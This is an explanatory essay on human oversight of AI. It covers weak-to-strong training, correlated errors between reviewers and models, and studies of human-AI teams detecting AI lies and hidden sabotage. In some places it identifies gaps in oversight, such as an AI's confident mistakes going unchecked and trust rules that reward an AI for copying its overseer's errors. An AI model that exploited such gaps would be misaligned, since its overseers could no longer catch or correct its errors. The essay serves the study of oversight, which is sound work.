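Weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model learns from a smaller one's labels, offers a way to study whether a student can learn what its supervisor is aiming at without copying the supervisor's errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had small language models stand in for human overseers and measured success as:

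share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Students usually did better than their supervisors. When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. The training behind this result also rewarded the student for confident answers of its own, even when they contradicted the supervisor. Students recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

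A student model can be right where its supervisor was wrong if it can't find a pattern in the supervisor's errors. Suppose the radiologist's 100 wrong labels are scattered at random among 1,000 scans. Most of her labels are right for any kind of tumour, so a program that learns the general pattern will tend to label even those 100 scans correctly. But if all 100 errors are smooth tumours that she called harmless, the program can learn the pattern "smooth means harmless" as easily as anything else she teaches. Shared concepts help the program represent that pattern. This is consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that students gained more from teachers whose errors differed from their own.

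Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but they warn that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's, because large models learn from so much human writing. A developer could test for copying by giving the trained program images of smooth tumours that biopsies confirmed as cancer, and comparing its misses with those of a program that learned from biopsy results.

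## When does a different way of thinking outweigh an easily read one?

Training an AI toward its overseers' concepts can make its reasoning easier to follow, but it can also teach the AI their mistakes. One way to compare the two effects is to count the errors a reviewer misses and the false alarms she raises.

### Two reviewers of the same program

Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question about each scan and is wrong on 10% of them. A hospital can choose between two reviewers. Each judges every scan herself and objects when the program's answer differs from hers.

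The first reviewer shares the program's concepts and follows its reasoning easily. She is wrong on 5% of scans, but her errors correlate with the program's at 0.5. The second reviewer groups tumours differently from the program and struggles to follow its reasoning. She is wrong on 20% of scans, but her errors correlate with the program's at 0.1.

The earlier formula for shared errors gives the number of the program's errors that each reviewer misses. The reviewer's other errors are false alarms, because they fall on scans that the program got right.

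| Per 1,000 scans | Shares the program's concepts | Has different concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Program errors missed | 38 | 32 |
| Program errors caught | 62 | 68 |
| False alarms | 12 | 168 |
| Share of objections that are right | 84% | 29% |

These numbers are illustrative, and the gap of 0.4 between the two correlations favors the second reviewer, because switching to a different model family lowered the correlation by only about 0.1 in Gorbett and colleagues' tests.

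The second reviewer catches about 6 more errors but raises about 156 more false alarms, so she is the better choice only if missing an error is more than about 27 times as harmful as raising a false alarm. That may be true if the error is a missed cancer and the false alarm leads only to a second look at the scan. It is less likely if each false alarm leads to a biopsy.

Her own error rate matters a great deal. The next table keeps her error correlation at 0.1 and changes only how often she is wrong:

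| Second reviewer's error rate | Errors missed | False alarms | Objections that are right | She is the better choice if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 38 | 70% | 1 false alarm |
| 10% | 19 | 81 | 50% | 3.7 false alarms |
| 20% | 32 | 168 | 29% | 27 false alarms |
| 30% | 44 | 256 | 18% | never the better choice |

Once she is wrong on more than about a quarter of scans, she misses more errors than the first reviewer does, and her different concepts no longer help.

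How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after the reviewer objects. If her answer replaces the program's, every final answer is hers, and the hospital would make 50 errors per 1,000 scans with the first reviewer and 200 with the second, compared with 100 with the program alone. If a third person settles each disagreement, the second reviewer leads to fewer final errors only if that person is right at least 96.5% of the time.

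The balance also shifts as the AI improves. If the program were wrong on only 1% of scans, the second reviewer would catch 4 of its 10 errors in every 1,000 scans and raise 194 false alarms. About 98% of her objections would be wrong, and her colleagues might stop taking them seriously.

Researchers often test only for complementarity, meaning whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that this yes-or-no test ignores how large the gain is and what it takes to achieve. They also point out that nobody can apply the test until the correct answers are known. The hospital would face both problems. Catching 6 more errors would mean dealing with 161 more objections. The hospital could count the objections straight away, but it would need biopsy results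 to know how many errors those objections had caught.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

The comparison so far assumed that the program's error rate is known, but an overseer may have only a rough idea of it for a new model or a new kind of task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out when a person can still be sure of gaining from an AI's advice.

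The model applies to a radiologist who estimates the size of tumours with help from a program. She can run the program on as many scans as she likes, so she can easily learn how closely its estimates follow her own. Learning how closely its estimates follow the true sizes is harder, because it requires surgery.

She measures every size as a distance from the average and starts from the best estimate she can make alone. She then adds the program's estimate, multiplied by some positive weight. She wants a weight that will reduce her average squared error whatever the program's true quality, within the range she considers possible. Byun and Wilder prove that such a weight exists only if:

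largest possible error covariance < smallest possible covariance of the AI's estimates with the truth × person's noise share

The error covariance is the error correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the two parties' errors. The covariance with the truth measures how useful the AI's estimates are at worst. The person's noise share is the fraction of the variance in her estimates that is unrelated to the true size.

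Suppose the true sizes and the program's estimates each have a variance of 1, and half of the variance in the radiologist's estimates is noise. Her average squared error alone is then 0.5. If the program's covariance with the truth is at least 0.4, the limit on error covariance is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The guaranteed reduction in her squared error is the square of the distance below that limit, divided by the variance of the program's estimates:

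| Largest possible error covariance | Her squared error with the program, at worst |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 or more | no guaranteed improvement |

A more skilled radiologist can tolerate less overlap. If only a fifth of the variance in her estimates were noise, the limit would fall from 0.2 to 0.08. If her errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, any AI that is sure to be at least slightly informative guarantees a gain. Byun and Wilder prove a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment. There, the person overrules her own judgement only when even a pessimistic reading of the AI's signal supports doing so.

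If the radiologist knows how good the program is, she can gain from any signal that adds something to her own. Suppose the program's estimates have a covariance of 0.45 with hers. If their covariance with the truth is 0.6, the best weight to give them is 0.15. If it is 0.4, they covary more with her estimates than with the truth, and the best weight is −0.05. She would gain in either case if she knew the covariance with the truth. If she knows only that it is between 0.4 and 0.6, any nonzero weight could make her estimates worse.

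This suggests that establishing an AI's reliability reduces the need for its errors to differ from the overseer's, although Byun and Wilder do not draw that conclusion. Suppose surgery on a sample of patients showed that the program's covariance with the truth was at least 0.55. The radiologist could then safely give its estimates a weight of 0.1, even though the program had not changed.

However, reliability on one topic may not carry over to another. Byun and Wilder fitted a rule for combining human and AI forecasts of social science results, leaving out one topic at a time and testing the rule on that topic. On studies of how a message's framing affects people, the rule did about as well as one fitted to that topic, but on studies of attitudes to immigration, its squared error was about six times as large.

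### Can a prompt make an AI err differently?

Byun and Wilder also measured error correlations in two sets of real forecasts. One had 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions about matters such as prices and political violence. The other covered the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They compared the human forecasts with those of GPT-5 on the first set and GPT-5-mini on the second, then tried prompts meant to make the models' errors differ from people's. The table shows the error correlations for three of these prompts:

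| Instruction to the model | Forecasting questions | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Predict the human error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.18 |
| Take a contrary view | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| Reason differently from a first attempt | 0.97 | 0.21 |

Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, only the contrary prompt on the survey experiments made the correlation negative, and the benefit was small. Combining the model's contrary forecasts with people's lowered squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone, but using the model's ordinary forecasts instead already lowered it by about 3%. The contrary prompt also made the model's own forecasts less accurate.

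The correlation of 0.96 may not hold for other forecasts, because either the questions were unusually misleading or something went wrong in preparing the data. The human forecasters' average squared error on those questions was 0.514, about twice what they would have scored by answering 50% every time, and telling GPT-5 to give an unreasonable forecast more than halved its error. The survey experiments' results are more believable. They showed a modest positive correlation that most prompts barely changed.

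### When people ignore an AI that disagrees

An AI that makes different mistakes from its user is of little help if the user ignores it. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* builds on evidence that people judge an AI largely by whether it agrees with them when they feel sure. If the AI often contradicts them in those cases, they may also ignore it in cases where they need help.

The paper turns this into a simple rule. When a person feels sure, she keeps her own answer. When she is unsure, the probability that she follows the AI equals the share of her sure cases on which it agrees with her. The number of errors they make together is:

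team errors = A + B + (C − B) × d

A is the number of errors she makes where she feels sure. B is the number of errors the AI makes where she is unsure, and C is the number she would make there herself. d is the share of her sure cases on which the AI disagrees with her.

Suppose a radiologist feels sure about 600 of 1,000 scans and is wrong on 30 of them. She is unsure about the other 400 and would be wrong on 120 of those, so she makes 150 errors when working alone. She could work with any of three programs:

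| Program | Disagrees where she is sure | Its errors where she is unsure | Team errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built to agree | 0% | 100 | 130 |
| Compromise | 10% | 60 | 96 |
| Built to help where she is weak | 50% | 40 | 110 |

The third program gives the best advice on the difficult scans, but she ignores half of it. The compromise does better because she follows it more often.

The paper's proof that a single model can't be best at both aims also shows that the loss from compromising between them grows as the model approaches the best agreement it can reach. The loss grows faster when the person's confident judgements are less accurate. The proof assumes a simple type of model and two conflicting aims.

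The proposed remedy is to train two models. One learns to match the person's answers where she feels sure, and the other learns to be right where she is unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it needs no input about how sure she feels. In the example, a system that agreed with her on every scan she felt sure about and gave the third program's advice on the others would reduce the team's errors to 70.

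The test of this idea used pictures of five kinds of everyday object, which people usually recognise, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. People alone were right on 65% of the pictures.

| Source of the advice | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| One standard model | 70% | 69% |
| One model trained to agree | 62% | 61% |
| One model trained for cases where people are unsure | 61% | 70% |
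| One model trained for the best team result | 65% | 71% |
| Two models, with the more confident one giving advice | 83% | 75% |

The team was 6 percentage points more accurate with the two-model system than with the standard model. Some of that gain may reflect better advice, since the two-model system was 13 points more accurate than the standard model when each worked alone. The team was still less accurate than the two-model system alone.

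This test simulated how people would respond to the AI, and no one saw its advice. The researchers collected 4,644 human judgements of 500 pictures and used them to estimate people's accuracy and confidence on the rest. The conflict between agreeing and helping therefore depends on the assumed rule for trust. If people followed an AI at a fixed rate on the cases where they were unsure, contradicting them elsewhere would have no downside. People also don't always keep their own answers, and some participants in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial switched sides.

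The remedy has a more serious drawback for oversight. A perfect program would disagree with the radiologist on the 30 scans where she was confidently wrong. Under the rule, she would ignore those corrections and trust the program slightly less elsewhere, so the team would make 36 errors. If the program instead repeated her 30 mistakes but made no others, the team would make only 30 errors. The rule therefore rewards an AI for copying its overseer's most confident mistakes, which she is least likely to recheck.

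### What happens when people and AI work together

Experiments with real people give broader evidence on whether human judgement adds anything to an AI's. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, adjusted for small samples, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone, by 0.23.

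The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. For example, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people reached 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

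These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022–23 showed no overall effect. A newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, which includes language models and image generators. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies had also tested the AI alone. It shrank to 0.20 when the researchers excluded unusual experiments.

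To check the automated analysis, an agent from a different model family reviewed samples of the first agents' decisions and agreed with 90% of those at the first screening stage. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. They checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves.

Neither synthesis measured how far people and AI shared concepts or errors, so neither tests whether shared or different concepts are better. An average loss of accuracy may also be acceptable in oversight if the person catches a few very serious errors. The results do show that people often fail to benefit from an AI's advice even when it could correct their mistakes. Using a formula to combine separate judgements from people and AI can work better. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes the success of such combinations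 in Zöller and colleagues' study to doctors and AI models making different errors.

People may do better if they can learn when the AI is right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants had explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When participants had both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero.

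This fits the inference from Byun and Wilder's theorem, since feedback is one way to establish how reliable an AI is. The evidence is only correlational, because none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Feedback is also harder to provide in practice than in an experiment. For example, a radiologist may never learn whether a patient she sent home had cancer.

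Conversation may help people use an AI that is often wrong. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. After allowing for differences between people and questions, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and that a small Llama model, which scored only 39% alone, raised it by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

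Riedl and Weidmann found a different pattern when they applied the same analysis to Bansal and colleagues' experiments, in which people saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. People achieved only 21–38% of the gain available from always picking the better of their own answer and the AI's. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. The two sets of experiments used different tasks and models, so the ability to reply may not explain the whole difference.

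People whose messages showed a better grasp of what the AI knew gained more from working with it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. The people who did best alone did not always do best with the AI, so a hospital that compared two reviewers only by their unaided error rates could choose the one who would do worse with the AI.

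## Which oversight arrangements keep both benefits?

An organisation can change which cases reach its reviewers, what they see, and who else checks the same work, so it doesn't have to choose between a reviewer who follows the AI easily and one who makes different mistakes. Researchers have tested some of these arrangements with people, while others exist only as designs.

### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

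In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model, each labeled accurate or inaccurate after careful checking. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence.

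The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of online raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5% and the raters on 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The team chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

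This arrangement saves human effort because people judge only 15% of the sentences, and their judgement stays independent if they don't see the AI's answer. However, nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. The accuracy figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences that no person judged.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences, using a separate group of raters for each. The table covers seven of them. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically clear difference from raters who had no help.

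| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% (better) | worse |
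| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (better) | worse |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

Only the quotations clearly improved accuracy across the 280 sentences, to 73.3%. A rater can compare a quotation with a sentence without following the AI's reasoning, and she has no verdict to copy. A mammogram program could similarly mark a region and show similar past scans with their biopsy results, without recommending whether to recall the patient. The AI would still choose the evidence, so a reviewer could miss whatever it left out.

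When the team collected more ratings with quotations and took the majority verdict, accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose to 91.3%. Each difficult sentence took roughly 25 minutes of human time, spread over about six raters. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds.

In a later round, raters had become much better at doing the task without help, and the quotations no longer made a clear difference. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. An arrangement that helps beginners may therefore need to change as they gain experience.

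### Do these gains carry over to safety tasks?

Jain led two follow-up studies. One of them, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), tested knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of 952 questions, and the majority answer of unaided human raters was right on 49.9%. Using confidence to choose between the two answers gave 69.3%, a gain over the model alone that was too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

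People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given about 78% accuracy. On the three deception tasks, combining unaided people's answers with the AI's did not improve accuracy. The AI's confidence on those tasks was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also had the AI break hard questions into smaller ones and pass people the parts it was unsure about. This helped with some factual and reading questions but produced no correct answers on 17 deception questions. Unaided raters had answered 9 of those correctly. The AI had broken the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, into smaller questions but had not asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

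The larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Groups of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Picking the right answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0%. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped more with each other than either model's did with people's.

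The next table shows how Sonnet and unaided people did on the test items. The "combined" column gives results for the best of three rules for choosing between their answers. This slightly overstates how well the combination does, because the rule was chosen after the results were known.

| Task | People | Sonnet | Combined | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 80.4% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
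| Cultural knowledge | 71.0% | 72.8% | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| Detecting an AI's lies | 46.9% | 46.6% | 48.0% | 61.5% |
| Detecting hidden sabotage | about 61% | 68.9% | 69.8% | 84.9% |
| Refusing unsafe robot tasks | 84.7% | 78.3% | 79.3% | 88.3% |
| Predicting which reply a user preferred | 46.1% | 53.4% | 53.2% | 70.4% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 49.2% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| Judging when groups should be treated differently | 37.9% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 91.4% |

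People and Sonnet together clearly beat Sonnet alone only on facts and cultural knowledge. On facts, Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 89.2%, so switching to that model would have helped more than adding people. The gains in detecting lies and sabotage were small enough to be due to chance. On robot tasks, the combination beat Sonnet but did worse than people alone.

Sonnet's confidence was a poor guide on the robot tasks because it often gave the same wrong answer every time. For this reason, one rule based on confidence missed 39 cases where people correctly refused unsafe tasks. Letting people veto Sonnet's acceptances might work better. On tasks that named specific objects and actions, a veto would have blocked 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, but also 15 safe ones. Nobody has tested this rule on new cases.

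People with AI help were a less useful check on Sonnet. When Sonnet was wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups shown three possible answers with reasons were right 20.6% of the time. Accuracy fell similarly when groups broke tasks into parts with Gemini's help. Shi and colleagues did not assign people to these conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. They also did not test showing evidence without answers, the form of help that had worked best for fact-checking.

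### One system explains and another looks for faults

A hospital could also use separate systems for explaining and checking. One would explain its readings in terms the radiologist knows. The other would look only for faults in those readings, using different data or methods, such as training on biopsy results instead of radiologists' labels. The radiologist could use its warnings to decide which scans to re-examine, even if she couldn't follow how it reached them.

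The translator from *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* is a partial test of this idea. On school mathematics problems, the original solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a model that learned to solve and explain together. During training, the translator lost reward for making wrong answers look convincing. However, in the paper, a translation counts as faithful if it keeps the final answer, so its steps may differ from those that produced the answer.

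*AutoResearch* (2026), which describes AI agents that carry out research, separates the critic from the agent that did the work. The critic sees the hypothesis, plan, results and criteria, but not the other agent's reasoning, so it cannot copy that reasoning. If both agents use the same model, they may still make the same mistakes independently.

A fault-finder also raises false alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Suppose a program misreads 100 of 1,000 scans and a radiologist misses 37 of those errors. A fault-finder with the same rates as the experts would flag about 16 of the 37, along with about 90 of the 900 correct readings. It would catch fewer if the errors she missed were also harder for it to find.

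No published experiment appears to have tested the full combination of human overseers, an AI that explains, and a fault-finder built on different data or methods.

### Overseers from different disciplines

People trained in different fields may notice different problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing oversight by role. A radiologist would correct individual reports, developers would watch for declining performance across many cases, and a compliance officer could use patients' reports to require retraining. This lets each person work with familiar concepts, but somebody has to coordinate them and make sure that each kind of error is someone's responsibility. The proposal is a framework without experimental results.

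A hospital could instead ask specialists from different fields to judge the same case. By the earlier formula for a panel, three people count as 1.5 independent judges if their errors correlate at 0.5, and as about 2.1 if their errors correlate at 0.2. No published test seems to show whether mixing disciplines lowers the correlation this much when people oversee AI. A specialist from another field may also be less accurate, which could cancel the benefit.

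The nearest evidence comes from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. The overlap between criticisms was 21% for pairs of AI reviewers and 3% for pairs of human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were not similar to any human reviewer's, so a mixed panel would cover more issues than people alone. But the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, which may have led them to the same obvious points. The study also did not compare reviewers from different disciplines.

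Giving every panel member the same AI critique could make their judgements less varied. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read one AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is too little evidence to establish an effect, but panel members can avoid the risk by recording their own judgements before they read the critique.

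### Measuring the overlap before relying on a reviewer

An organisation can test any of these arrangements on its own cases. Amoei and colleagues recommend that a hospital record each clinician's diagnosis before she sees the model's, run a fixed version of the model on the same information, and compare both with a reference diagnosis. The model should not see the clinician's answer either. In a trial they cite, a model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first.

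Their invented example, described earlier, gives this table for 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| **Total** | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician could catch 60 of the model's 75 errors, and the model could catch 80 of hers. They share 15 errors, about twice as many as expected by chance. They disagree on 140 cases, and Amoei and colleagues would send each of these to another clinician, so the hospital has to budget for those reviews as well as the audit.

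How many cases the hospital needs depends on the decision it has to make. If the true rate of shared errors is 1.5%, typical audits would give these estimates:

| Cases in the audit | Shared errors found | 95% range for the shared-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.9–2.5% |
| 5,000 | 75 | 1.2–1.9% |
| 20,000 | 300 | 1.3–1.7% |

A thousand cases are enough to show that this pair shares more errors than chance predicts, but showing that a pair's errors are nearly independent takes many more. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a pair that shares more than 1.2 times as many errors as chance predicts. With 1,000 cases, the hospital could be confident that a pair meets that limit only if it found at most two shared errors, even though chance alone would produce seven. A pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of that size, and 60% of audits with 20,000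 cases.

The limit may also be too strict. In Shi and colleagues' study, people and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items, about 1.7 times the rate expected by chance, yet people could have corrected many of Sonnet's errors. A limit based on a ratio can penalise accurate pairs. If a clinician and a model each err on 2% of cases and share 2 errors per 1,000, they share five times as many as expected by chance, but far fewer than the 15 in the example. So the hospital should also limit the number of shared errors, with a tighter limit for those that could cause serious harm. If serious harm is possible in 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 cases would include only about ten of them.

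After the first audit, Amoei and colleagues would repeat it with clinicians using the model, because clinicians may copy its mistakes. If the clinician in the example copied the model's answer in a fifth of cases, she would miss 27 of its 75 errors instead of 15. The hospital could also plant errors, as in *EduPanel*, to learn more quickly how often reviewers catch them. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own, so they can't replace the audit.

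Amoei and colleagues recommend a new audit after any major change to the model. The hospital may also need one when its reviewers change, since the fact-checkers who benefited from quotations at first no longer did after more practice.
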